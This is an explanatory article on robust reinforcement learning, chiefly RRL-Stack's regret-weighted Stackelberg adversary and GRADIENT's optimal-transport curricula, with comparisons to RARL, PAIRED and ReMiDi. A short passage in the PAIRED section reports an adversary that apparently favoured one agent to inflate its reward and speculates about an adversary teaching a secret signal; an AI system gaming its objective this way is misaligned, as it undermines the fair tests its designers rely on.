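# Ding Zhao's work on robust reinforcement learning: adversarial training games and optimal-transport curricula

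## Why robust training can make an agent too cautious

In reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning, an agent tries actions, collects rewards, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. Robust reinforcement learning aims for an agent that still does well when the conditions of use differ from those of training. A common method is to make training harder, often by adding a second learner, the adversary, which controls part of the environment and works against the agent. But an agent trained against the worst conditions may perform much worse in ordinary ones, or may learn nothing useful at all. Researchers use the word "over-conservative" for both problems.

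Ding Zhao's group at Carnegie Mellon University published two methods in 2022 for choosing the situations in which an agent trains. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, by Peide Huang, Mengdi Xu, Fei Fang and Zhao, introduced RRL-Stack, which uses an adversary that gains from keeping the task solvable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation*, by the same four with Jiacheng Zhu and Laixi Shi, introduced GRADIENT, which leads the agent from easy tasks to hard ones. It computes the path with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. Huang, the first author of both papers, was Zhao's doctoral student. Zhao leads the Safe AI Laboratory, which the university says aims to develop trustworthy AI that is robust, safe and able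 to generalise.

### From the simulator to the world

At each moment the agent observes a *state*, a description of its situation. For a car joining a highway, that might be the positions and speeds of the cars nearby. The agent picks an *action*, such as changing lane, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network serves as the rule, and training adjusts its weights. The *return* is the total reward that the agent collects in one episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

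$$R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one environment, and problems arise because it considers only one.

That environment is usually a simulator, because training in the real world is costly and risky, as Tanabe, Sato and colleagues note in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (2022), a paper on worst-case robustness. No simulator gets everything right. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) give the example of a two-legged walker that trains on carpet and then has to walk on ice. Its policy is suited to the grip of carpet, so a push that moved it forward there may make its foot slide on ice. Delay causes similar problems, because a command that takes effect a few steps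 late is applied in a different state from the one the policy chose it for. And a car that has trained only among drivers who make room has never lost any reward by cutting in, so its training hasn't discouraged it from doing so.

### The worst-case goal and the adversary

The classical answer is to judge a policy by how badly it can do across many environments. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a survey from Zhao's group, write the goal as

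$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{U \in \mathcal{F}}\ J(\pi, U)$$

where $J$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $U$ is whatever the designer is unsure of (the friction, say) and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of values that $U$ may take. It reads from the inside out. For each policy, find the $U$ that hurts it most and note the return there, then pick the policy for which that lowest return is highest. Hence the name *maximin*. No probabilities appear in it, so a condition that turns up once in a million episodes weighs as much as an everyday one, provided that it is in the set. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a recent benchmark library, still gives this as the goal of classical robust methods.

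The idea came into reinforcement learning from control engineering. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (conference paper 2000, journal article 2005), Morimoto and Doya borrowed from H∞ control, a theory that treats errors in the model of a machine as if they were outside forces disturbing the machine. They trained an "actor" to find the best control alongside a "disturber" to find the worst push. The reward included a term that grew with the square of the disturbance, which penalized the disturber for large pushes.

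Morimoto and Doya tested a robust controller and an ordinary one on swinging a pendulum up and holding it there. Both learned the task with a pendulum of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. When they raised the weight to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3, the robust controller still succeeded and the ordinary one failed. Under the original conditions, though, the ordinary controller needed fewer swings, so even this early work showed a drawback of robustness, if only in one small simulation. Morimoto and Doya also remark that if disturbances are penalized too lightly, their equations yield no suitable policy.

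In 2017, Pinto and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks and called the method Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL). They named the agent to be deployed the *protagonist*. At every step, the protagonist and the adversary both see the state and act. The protagonist then receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$, which makes the game *zero-sum*. The protagonist's policy is trained for a number of rounds while the adversary's stays frozen, then they swap, and this repeats until both policies converge.

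In five simulated control tasks, the adversary pushed at chosen points, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. The resulting policies mostly coped better than ordinary ones when the mass or friction changed. With no disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 against 5,093 for ordinary training on a running robot called HalfCheetah, and 5,854 against 5,418 on the walker. It tied on an inverted pendulum and trailed by roughly one per cent on the hopper and a swimming robot. These results are evidence against the claim that worst-case training always makes agents too cautious.

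The designer sets the adversary's strength and can set it too high. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an "unreasonably strong adversary" can always keep the protagonist from doing its task.

### Three charges against the zero-sum design

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that RARL has done well in many tasks, but they argue that its design does not account for the order in which training and use happen, rewards the adversary for making tasks impossible, and relies on updates that may never converge.

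In RARL, the protagonist and the adversary choose their strategies at the same time. The usual solution of such a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In practice, however, an engineer trains a policy and fixes it before finding out how the world affects it. Huang and colleagues argue that a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds to it, fits better. The protagonist leads, and the adversary, which represents the world, follows.

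Whether the order of moves matters depends on the strategies available. Suppose a car must pick one of two lanes and an adversary can block one of them. If the car commits first, the adversary blocks its lane and the car scores 0. If the adversary commits first, the car takes the open lane and scores 1. No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, since one side would always do better to switch. But if both sides can choose a lane by tossing a coin, the car can get through half the time, whoever moves first. In zero-sum games where players can mix their strategies, the order doesn't matter and the Nash and Stackelberg solutions agree.

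That agreement can fail with neural networks, because it depends on being able to blend two strategies and get a payoff in between. If one network steers left around a barrier and another steers right, averaging their weights may give a network that drives into the barrier, rather than one that goes left half the time. The expected return is neither concave in the protagonist's weights nor convex in the adversary's, so the best return the protagonist can guarantee by moving first (the maximin value) may be lower than what it gets when the adversary has to move first (the minimax value).

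Huang and colleagues also adapt a textbook result that favours leading. If the adversary has exactly one best response to each policy, the protagonist's return in a Stackelberg equilibrium is at least as high as in the best Nash equilibrium. This is because the protagonist, as leader, can always commit to its Nash strategy, and the adversary's single best response is then its own Nash strategy.

This argument is sound, but it counts against the algorithms more than the worst-case goal. The maximin formula already has the right order, in which the policy is chosen first and the worst case is then found for that policy. A Stackelberg game with a purely hostile follower reduces to the same formula, so it is just as pessimistic.

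A more fundamental objection is that a zero-sum adversary can make the task impossible. It is rewarded for reducing the protagonist's reward, so its ideal environment is one in which nothing the protagonist does helps. Its reward doesn't distinguish difficult tasks the protagonist could learn from and impossible ones. In a simulated highway merge, Huang and colleagues found that such an adversary, controlling another car, learned to block the main lane before the protagonist could enter it, so the protagonist could only run into the end of the ramp. A designer can guard against this by limiting the adversary's powers, as earlier methods did with bounded forces or a penalty on large pushes, but must then know in advance how much power is too much. RRL-Stack instead changes what the adversary is rewarded for.

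A toy game shows how the updates can fail. Let the return be the product $\theta\psi$, where the protagonist adjusts the number $\theta$ to increase the product and the adversary adjusts $\psi$ to decrease it. The equilibrium is at $\theta = \psi = 0$. If the players alternate small steps, each in the direction that immediately improves its own result, they circle the equilibrium and never reach it. Huang and colleagues say that similar failures can occur even in linear-quadratic systems, which are among the simplest in control theory, partly because the protagonist's environment changes as the adversary learns.

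Pinto and colleagues reported something close to the opposite. Over 50 runs per task from different random starting points, RARL gave better average returns than ordinary training on the four tasks they plotted, and its results on the hopper varied much less between runs. Both findings can hold because the tasks and the adversaries' powers differed. The risk of instability in adversarial training seems to depend on the set-up, and the 2017 results are a reason not to call instability inevitable.

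### Two meanings of "over-conservative"

An agent may pay too much for its protection. Imagine two policies with these returns:

| | Ordinary conditions | Worst conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Bold policy | 100 | 10 |
| Careful policy | 40 | 20 |

Maximin picks the careful policy because its worst-case score is 20, compared with 10 for the alternative. On average, however, the careful policy scores higher only if the worst conditions occur more than six times in seven. If those conditions are rare, the agent gives up 60 points on most days to save 10 on a few.

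The other meaning is that the agent learns nothing because no action helps. If every policy earns the same low return in the environment the adversary has chosen, training there gives no basis for preferring one policy to another. "Cautious" seems an odd word for the result, since the car at the end of the ramp is not guarding against anything.

These two problems need different fixes. An agent that gives up too much performance to guard against the worst case needs a training goal that gives that case less weight, which means accepting some risk. An agent training in an environment where no policy could do better needs a different environment, and the change sacrifices no protection.

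Huang and colleagues write that when tasks are impossible, the protagonist may settle on an overly conservative strategy or fail to learn any meaningful policy. The blocked lane is an example of the second outcome. Their point about the order of moves does not directly concern either outcome, though unstable updates can also leave an agent that has learned little. In that case, good actions exist but training fails to settle on them.

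### When caution is worth its price

The figures in the table favor the bold policy because its worst result, 10, is only poor. If that result were a crash scored at −1,000, the careful policy would have the higher average return whenever the worst conditions came up in more than one in eighteen episodes. Often nobody knows how frequently those conditions will come up, and maximin doesn't require an estimate. For a machine that can kill someone, it may be sensible to give up some return every day.

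Xu and colleagues say robustness is even more important in safety-critical applications because it helps avoid catastrophic failures. They also observe that the usual benchmarks rarely trigger catastrophic events and so underestimate the risk. Low scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a policy is too cautious, since they can reflect the slowness that comes with care but rarely the disasters that care prevents.

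Xu and colleagues suggest that improving any aspect of trustworthiness may lower the best performance an agent can reach on its task. For instance, training against adversarial disturbances may "over-smooth" a policy, so that it responds too little to real differences between situations. They liken this to the no-free-lunch theorem and say that the right balance depends on the application. They call these ideas hypotheses and give no measurement of how much return an agent loses for a given amount of protection.

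Xu and colleagues warn that training with adversaries "could result in over-conservative policies and training instabilities". They recommend adversaries that obey known rules or, as in RRL-Stack, are limited by the agent's own performance. They also describe *distributionally robust* methods, in which the designer supplies partial knowledge of how likely the various conditions are and the agent prepares for the worst distribution consistent with that knowledge. These methods tend to give less conservative policies, though how to choose the set of distributions remains unclear.

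Researchers still disagree about how to balance robustness against ordinary performance. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it assumes an environment hostile to the agent, and points to methods that average over a chosen portion of the possible environments. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the ordinary return rather than the worst-case return, provided the worst-case return doesn't fall from one update to the next.

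In the survey they co-wrote, Huang, Xu and Zhao expect robust training to sacrifice some performance. In the RRL-Stack paper, which they also co-wrote, they claim policies that are robust without being overly conservative. Both positions can hold if part of the usual loss is avoidable because it comes from training in situations that no policy could have handled. Only experiments can determine how large that part is.

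## Training against an adversary that keeps the task solvable

RRL-Stack adds a second term to the zero-sum adversary's score. This term rewards the adversary when a good driver could have done well on the same road, which reduces its incentive to block a lane.

### The adversary's objective

Let $R$ be the protagonist's expected return in an environment and $V^*$ the highest return that any policy could get there. The adversary looks for the environment that maximises

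$$-\alpha R + (1-\alpha)V^*$$

where the adversary weight α lies between 0 and 1. The protagonist still just maximises $R$, though as the leader it does so knowing how the adversary will respond. Huang and colleagues took the idea of mixing from α-maxmin utility, an economic model of a person who weighs the worst outcome against the best.

At α = 1, $V^*$ drops out and the game becomes the worst-case one. At α = 0.5, the objective is half of $V^* - R$, the protagonist's *regret*, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible. At α = 0, the adversary ignores the protagonist's return and picks the environment with the highest possible return.

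Huang and colleagues do not rearrange their formula, but doing so shows why the halfway point matters:

$$\alpha(V^*-R) + (1-2\alpha)V^*$$

The adversary is rewarded for regret at any α above 0. But when α exceeds 0.5, the coefficient of $V^*$ is negative, so the adversary also gains by lowering the best return any policy can achieve.

Suppose a car is joining a highway and the adversary can choose among three environments, with these invented returns:

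| | $R$ | $V^*$ | Adversary's score | at α = 0.1 | at α = 0.5 | at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 9 | 10 | 10 − 19α | 8.1 | 0.5 | −7.1 |
| Assertive car | 2 | 8 | 8 − 10α | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| Blocked lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary picks the open road when α is below 2/9, the assertive car when α is between 2/9 and 0.8, and the blocked lane when α is above 0.8. Only the assertive car gives the protagonist useful practice.

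The range depends on how the designer scores failure. If hitting the end of the ramp loses 5 points, the blocked lane becomes (−5, −5) and its score for the adversary is 10α − 5. The upper limit then falls from 0.8 to 0.65, and with a penalty of 100 it falls to about 0.51. The limit depends on how far failure lies below the other outcomes, so multiplying every return by the same number, or adding the same number to each, does not change the range. An α of 0.5 or less is safe however large the penalty, because a hopeless environment has no regret and, at that α, its low $V^*$ does not raise the adversary's score.

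### One round of training

Since nobody knows $V^*$ in advance, RRL-Stack trains a third network, the *oracle agent*, to estimate it. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the protagonist against the current adversary and record a batch of episodes.
2. Run the oracle agent against the same adversary and record another batch.
3. Update the protagonist with Stack-PG, the algorithm described below.
4. Update the adversary, giving weight α to lowering the protagonist's return and 1 − α to raising the oracle's.
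5. Train the oracle agent against the new adversary until it stops improving.

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used for the oracle, and Huang and colleagues found that several optimisation steps per round were usually enough. As the protagonist masters one environment, its regret there shrinks, so the adversary has to look for a harder one. After training, the engineer keeps only the protagonist.

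### Anticipating the adversary

An ordinary policy gradient estimates how the return would change if the protagonist's weights θ moved a little while the adversary's weights ψ stayed put. But the adversary will react. Let $f(\theta,\psi)$ be the protagonist's return, $g(\theta,\psi)$ the adversary's objective and $r(\theta)$ the adversary's best response to θ. A leader that allows for the reaction should follow the *total derivative*:

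$$\frac{df}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} + \frac{dr}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \psi}$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second is the effect of θ on the return by way of the adversary's response.

There is no formula for $r$, but its slope can still be worked out. At a best response, no small change in ψ helps the adversary, so $\partial g/\partial\psi = 0$. This has to remain true as θ moves and the adversary follows, which means that

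$$\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial\theta\,\partial\psi} + \frac{dr}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial\psi^2} = 0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{dr}{d\theta} = -\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial\theta\,\partial\psi}\left(\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial\psi^2}\right)^{-1}$$

The implicit function theorem gives this slope. Stack-PG substitutes it into the total derivative and estimates all the terms from the recorded episodes. The result is an approximation because, in practice, the adversary takes only one step per round and is rarely at its best response.

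A game with one number per player shows the difference. Let the return be

$$f = 2\theta\psi + \tfrac12\psi^2 + \tfrac12\theta^2$$

which the protagonist maximises over θ and the adversary minimises over ψ. If both follow their ordinary gradients in very small steps, they circle the point (0, 0). With larger steps taken at the same moment, they spiral outwards. Taking turns does bring them inwards, but at a step size of 0.1 the distance shrinks by only about half a per cent per round, and replacing ½θ² with θ² is enough to make it grow by about 4 per cent instead.

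When the protagonist leads, the adversary's best response is ψ = −2θ. Substituting this gives a return of −(3/2)θ², whose derivative is −3θ. With the same step size, θ now shrinks by 30 per cent per round, and both θ and ψ converge to 0. They also converge to 0 if the original return contains θ² instead of ½θ², which makes the derivative −2θ.

The point (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium, because with ψ held at 0 the protagonist would gain by moving θ in either direction. It stays only because it accounts for ψ moving too. Huang and colleagues report a numerical example with the same contrast, in which the Stackelberg updates converge and ordinary gradient steps do not.

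### Settings and their costs

The inverse in the formula may not exist, because the matrix of second derivatives (the *Hessian*) can have directions with no curvature. Stack-PG therefore flips the matrix's sign and adds a damping term λ along its diagonal. In the toy game, λ = 1 changes the protagonist's step from −3θ to ψ − θ, which still leads to 0, but more slowly. As λ grows, the update first resembles LOLA, an earlier method in which an agent accounts for its opponent's next learning step. Eventually it becomes the ordinary policy gradient, which lacks the anticipation that is the reason for using Stack-PG.

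Computing the Hessian also takes a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the number of weights, so 10,000 weights mean 100 million second derivatives. Huang and colleagues name techniques for approximating the Hessian and its inverse but leave adding them to future work, so the published method suits small networks.

The designer also has to choose α. Distributionally robust training requires a similar choice of "robustness budget", which sets how far conditions may differ from the expected ones. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* that fixing the budget forces a trade-off between performance and robustness.

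RRL-Stack can tune α automatically instead. Let $u$ be the gradient that lowers the protagonist's return and $v$ the gradient that raises the oracle's. The tuning step solves

$$\min_{\alpha\in[0,1]}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert \alpha u + (1-\alpha)v\rVert^2$$

and so finds the mixture with the shortest combined step. This comes from a method for optimising several goals at once, and the resulting direction never advances one goal by sacrificing the other, at least for small steps. If everything that hurts the protagonist also hurts the oracle, $u$ and $v$ point in opposite directions, the combined step has length zero and the adversary stays where it is.

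The tuned α can exceed 0.5. For example, the solution is 0.9 when the two gradients are at right angles and $v$ is three times as long as the other. The exact solution would still not lower the oracle's return, but RRL-Stack smooths α with a moving average, so the weight in use can lag behind the exact solution and lower that return. Noisy gradients could have the same effect.

The oracle is another weak point. Training finds only a locally good policy, so any error in the oracle's estimate of $V^*$ is likely to be an underestimate. Suppose the oracle also scores only 2 against the assertive car. The regret then appears to be 0, and at α = 0.5 the adversary goes back to the open road, so the protagonist never practises a situation it could have learned to handle.

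### What the equilibrium guarantees

The theorem that favours leading over the best Nash equilibrium depends on the adversary having a single best response to every policy. Suppose the protagonist gets 10 if the adversary yields and 0 if it blocks, while the adversary scores the same either way. Yielding is then part of a Nash equilibrium in which the protagonist gets 10. But Huang and colleagues define the Stackelberg equilibrium by the worst of the adversary's best responses for the protagonist, so as leader the protagonist is guaranteed only 0.

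Such ties are to be expected. At α = 0.5, a protagonist that has mastered every environment has no regret in any of them, so the adversary is indifferent among them, including the one with the blocked lane. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, a paper on nested optimisation, notes that methods based on the implicit derivative usually assume the inner problem is strongly convex, which guarantees a single solution, but that reinforcement learning lacks strong convexity. One way around this is to give the follower a bonus for acting randomly, which makes its best response unique. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) derives the leader's gradient without assuming convexity.

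Leading also creates an odd incentive when α is below 1. Two policies on the invented roads illustrate this at α = 0.5. The first earns 10 on the open road and 7 against the assertive car. Its only regret is with the assertive car, so the adversary chooses that, and the protagonist gets 7. The second earns 8 on the open road and 7 against the assertive car. Its regret is largest on the open road, so the adversary chooses that, and the protagonist gets 8. The second policy therefore scores higher under the RRL-Stack objective, even though it is worse on the open road and no better against the assertive car. This cannot happen at α = 1. An ordinary policy gradient doesn't create this incentive either, because it ignores the adversary's response. The arithmetic does not show that a trained network would learn to drive badly on the easy road, but the total derivative does point in that direction.

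Even where the theorem holds, it covers only the return against the adversary used in training. At α = 0.5 that adversary avoids the blocked lane, but a car in real traffic may well meet one. An advantage in the training game also need not carry over to new opponents. *Stackelberg Policy Gradient* compared leaders, followers and simultaneous learners, and found that leaders did better during training, but that in a tournament both leaders and followers performed about as well as simultaneous learners.

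### PAIRED, the regret case

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) used regret before RRL-Stack did. It introduced PAIRED, in which a second agent, the *antagonist*, serves as the oracle. The adversary sets up an environment, and the protagonist and antagonist each attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. PAIRED has no adjustable α and uses no second derivatives, and its theory is based on Nash equilibrium.

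Dennis and colleagues proved that if the players reach a Nash equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly play a best response to the protagonist, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They also proved that if the rewards for success and failure differ enough, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimising worst-case regret will select such a policy. Maximin does not guarantee this, because a single environment where success is impossible gives every policy the same worst case.

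In the maze tests, the adversary placed the walls, the goal and the agent's starting position. PAIRED agents solved 40 per cent of trials in a hand-designed labyrinth and 18 per cent in a hand-designed maze. Agents trained against a purely hostile adversary solved 10 per cent in the labyrinth and none in the maze, and agents trained on random layouts solved no trials in either. On the simulated hopper, the adversary's strength rose over 300 rounds of training to match the agent's. At full strength, the hostile adversary drove the agent's return to zero and kept it there, while PAIRED's adversary left the task solvable.

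These results support an α of 0.5 over an α of 1. They also suggest that much of the benefit can come from changing only the reward, since PAIRED has no Stackelberg component.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that PAIRED's adversary seemed to tell the two agents apart, pushing the protagonist harder and making things easier for the antagonist. This widens the gap between them but makes the test unfair. The RRL-Stack adversary could do something similar if it acts at each step and can see the state. It could learn to yield only to a car that drives like the oracle. The task would remain solvable in principle, but the protagonist would be learning a secret signal. PAIRED can also be unstable in training. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) found that it could match newer methods, but only with careful tuning of the entropy setting, which controls how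 much randomness training encourages.

### When regret stops being useful

Regret is a good guide to what an agent should practise only if practice can reduce it. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a T-shaped maze where the goal is at the left or right end and the agent cannot see which. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end. The agent can only guess, which earns 0 on average, while a policy made for that particular maze would earn 1, so the agent's regret stays at 1 however long it trains. In ordinary mazes, regret is at most 0.9, so an adversary that maximises regret keeps presenting T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

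Their remedy, ReMiDi, plays the regret game in stages. When the first game reaches an equilibrium, the algorithm freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the environments the adversary chose. A new adversary then chooses from the others, and the process repeats. The worst regret among the remaining environments cannot rise from one stage to the next.

Beukman and colleagues tested this on a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. Sometimes the agent could see which lever was correct, and sometimes it had to guess, with the stakes ten times higher when guessing. Under ordinary regret training, the agent practised almost only the guessing rounds and failed even when it could see the correct lever. An agent trained with ReMiDi guessed equally badly but was perfect when it could see the correct lever. On the simulated HalfCheetah, ReMiDi scored 321, against −19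 for ordinary regret training.

They designed these tests to contain regret that no agent could remove, and they acknowledge that stalled learning has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. ReMiDi also requires knowing which sequences of observations can occur in which environments. For RRL-Stack, the danger is greatest where the oracle can adapt to something the protagonist cannot observe.

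A more practical problem is that most later methods cannot compute regret, because finding the optimal policy is intractable, as *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) explains. They use approximations instead. One common approximation compares the highest return so far in an environment with the agent's forecast of its return. Another averages the amounts by which the agent exceeded its forecast.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both approximations on 2,500 layouts of a robot navigation task, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The first was unrelated to whether the agent had anything left to learn and rose slightly with its success rate. The second was only weakly related to what the agent had left to learn, and was so noisy that it often favoured layouts the agent had already mastered. They suggest this is probably because the agent predicts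 its returns poorly when it can see little of its surroundings.

Rutherford and colleagues propose scoring each layout by *learnability*, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. The score is zero for tasks that the agent always or never solves and highest for those it solves half the time. In four test domains, training on high-scoring layouts produced more robust agents than training on random layouts or using established regret methods. In single-robot navigation, they also tried a near-exact measure of regret, $1-p$ on layouts known to be solvable, and it did as well as learnability. Without the restriction to solvable layouts it did badly, because impossible layouts then appeared to have the highest regret. This supports the regret objective but shows how much it depends on a sound estimate of $V^*$. RRL-Stack has to train an extra agent to get its estimate.

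Researchers have since taken different approaches. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) keeps regret because, under suitable rewards, an agent at the equilibrium of the regret game can solve every solvable environment. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) gives the environment designer the agent's scores on a range of test environments. These scores are more informative than regret alone, but this approach takes a lot of training because the designer learns only once from each full stretch of the agent's training.

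Learnability would need adapting before RRL-Stack could use it. It applies to tasks that end in success or failure and have no randomness in the environment, whereas a highway merge produces a range of returns. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the returns in such cases. But variance can also come from luck. An agent guessing coin tosses will succeed about half the time however long it trains, so that task would keep the highest possible score.

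## Building a curriculum with optimal transport

In GRADIENT, the designer specifies some easy tasks to start with and the hard tasks that the agent must eventually handle, and the algorithm generates a sequence of intermediate tasks between them. Unlike RRL-Stack and PAIRED, it does not use an adversary to choose training situations.

### Tasks as contexts

A *context* is the set of numbers that defines one task. Huang and colleagues tested GRADIENT on three kinds of context. In a maze, the context is the agent's starting position. For a point mass that must get through a wall, it is the position and width of the gap. For a robot arm that pushes a box, it is the box's target position on the table. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a context from a *task distribution*, which sets how often each one comes up.

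The designer supplies an easy *source* distribution and a hard *target* distribution. For the point mass, the source gaps are on average 4.25 units wide and in the middle of the wall, while the target gaps are about 0.5 units wide and 2.5 units off-centre. A *curriculum* is a sequence of distributions that leads from source to target.

In a corridor with the goal at cell 0, the source might put every start at cell 1 and the target every start at cell 9. If the agent has mastered cell 1 and moves at random elsewhere, it has a 1 in 4 chance of getting from cell 3 to cell 1 in two moves, but only a 1 in 256 chance of getting there from cell 9 in eight. An agent that starts at cell 9 will therefore seldom get a reward to learn from.

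Let β be how far the curriculum has moved, from 0 at the source to 1 at the target. (Huang and colleagues call it α.) Optimal transport moves the starting point, so at β = 0.5 every episode starts at cell 5. Steps of 0.25 give starts at cells 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, each only two cells beyond the last. If the curriculum instead mixed the two distributions, drawing from the target with probability β, then at β = 0.5 half the episodes would start at cell 1, half at cell 9 and none in between.

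### The idea from gradual domain adaptation

This plan comes from *gradual domain adaptation*, in which a classifier is adapted to a new kind of data through a series of small shifts. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) used American high-school portraits labelled by gender. A classifier trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 was 98 per cent accurate on other photographs from those years, but 75 per cent accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973.

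They then adapted the classifier without any new human labels. It labelled the newer photographs itself, and they trained a new classifier on the results. Accuracy rose to 77 per cent when they went straight to the latest photographs, and to 84 per cent when they worked through the intervening years. Their explanation is that most of the classifier's labels are still right after a small shift.

Kumar and colleagues also tried gradually adding more target images, but this did not help. The mixture in the corridor has the same weakness, because starts at cell 9 are rarer at first but just as unfamiliar.

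*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2022) proves a bound on the final classifier's error that grows with the total length of the path from source to target. The path is shortest when the intermediate distributions lie along the optimal-transport route, which Huang and colleagues used as their curriculum. The bound also includes an error term that grows with each round of self-labelling, so beyond some number of steps, adding more makes the bound worse. That error term doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because the agent receives true rewards at every stage and doesn't have to rely on its own labels.

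### One run of the algorithm

GRADIENT works as follows:

1. Choose the contexts, the source distribution and the target distribution.
2. Choose a distance between contexts, a step size for β and a threshold for the return.
3. Set β to 0, which makes the source the current distribution.
4. Train the agent on tasks from the current distribution until its return passes the threshold.
5. Increase β by one step, compute the new distribution and go back to training. Stop when the agent passes the threshold at β = 1.

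Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training. Huang and colleagues used steps between 0.05 and 0.2, and suggest that future versions could adapt the step size.

Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* that with a fixed distance, the route is set before training begins and the agent's performance affects only the pace. (Their method, CURROT, changes the route as the agent learns.) If many tasks along the route are impossible, the return may never reach the threshold and the curriculum stalls. Lowering the threshold lets the agent move on, but with less skill. Because the threshold applies to the average return, an agent can also pass by doing very well on most tasks while failing the rest.

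### Computing the halfway distribution

The Wasserstein distance treats probability as material to be moved. A *transport plan* θ states how much goes from each context $c$ to each context $c'$, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_d(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\theta} \sum_{c,c'} \theta(c,c')\, d(c,c')$$

In the corridor, all the material moves eight cells, so the distance is 8.

The distribution for a given β is a *Wasserstein barycentre*, a weighted average of source μ and target ν. It is the distribution ρ that minimises

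$$(1-\beta)\,W_2^2(\mu,\rho) + \beta\,W_2^2(\rho,\nu)$$

where $W_2^2$ is the transport cost when the price of each move is the squared distance. If all the starts are at a single cell $x$, this becomes $(1-\beta)(x-1)^2 + \beta(9-x)^2$, which is lowest at $x = 1 + 8\beta$. That gives cell 5 at the halfway point.

The squares are essential, but the equation Huang and colleagues print for the barycentre omits them. Without squares, the expression for the corridor is $(1-\beta)(x-1) + \beta(9-x)$, a straight line in $x$. It is smallest at cell 1 when β is below 0.5 and at cell 9 when β is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every cell from 1 to 9 ties. The triangle inequality gives the same result for any source and target, so a curriculum that followed the printed equation would stay at the source and then jump to the target.

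This looks like a slip in notation, because Huang and colleagues name McCann's interpolation, which *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) treats with squared distances, and the curricula they plot do move gradually. Their pseudocode also gives the weight β to the source, which would run the curriculum backwards, though the text has the right order. Anyone working from the paper would need to correct both.

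When there are many contexts, a computer can draw samples from the source and the target, pair them to minimize the total squared distance, and move each source sample the fraction β of the way to its partner. Suppose the source starts are at cells 1 and 2 and the target starts are at 8 and 10. Pairing 1 with 8 and 2 with 10 gives a total of 49 + 64 = 113, while the crossed pairing gives 81 + 36 = 117. The computer therefore uses the first pairing, and with β = 0.5 the new starts are at 4.5 and 6. Klink and colleagues found that a few hundred samples were typically enough and that pairing them took less than a fifth of a second. Huang and colleagues use Sinkhorn's algorithm, a faster approximation that blurs the plan slightly. The computation was still demanding enough that they tested only discrete or low-dimensional contexts, and they leave contexts such as images to future work.

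### Why earlier methods relied on Gaussians

Earlier curricula of this kind measured the gap between distributions with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

This divergence compares probabilities one context at a time, without accounting for how far apart the contexts are. If $p$ puts all its probability on cell 1, the divergence is infinite whether $q$ puts all of its probability on cell 2 or on cell 9.

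The divergence is also hard to calculate for arbitrary distributions. It has a simple formula for Gaussians (bell curves), so most of these methods describe their tasks with a Gaussian. This hides the other weakness. The KL-based blend of two equally wide bell curves centred on cells 1 and 9 is a bell curve centred on cell 5, which is what a curriculum needs. But when Klink and colleagues blended two separate flat blocks, the probability jumped from one block to the other without passing through the contexts between them.

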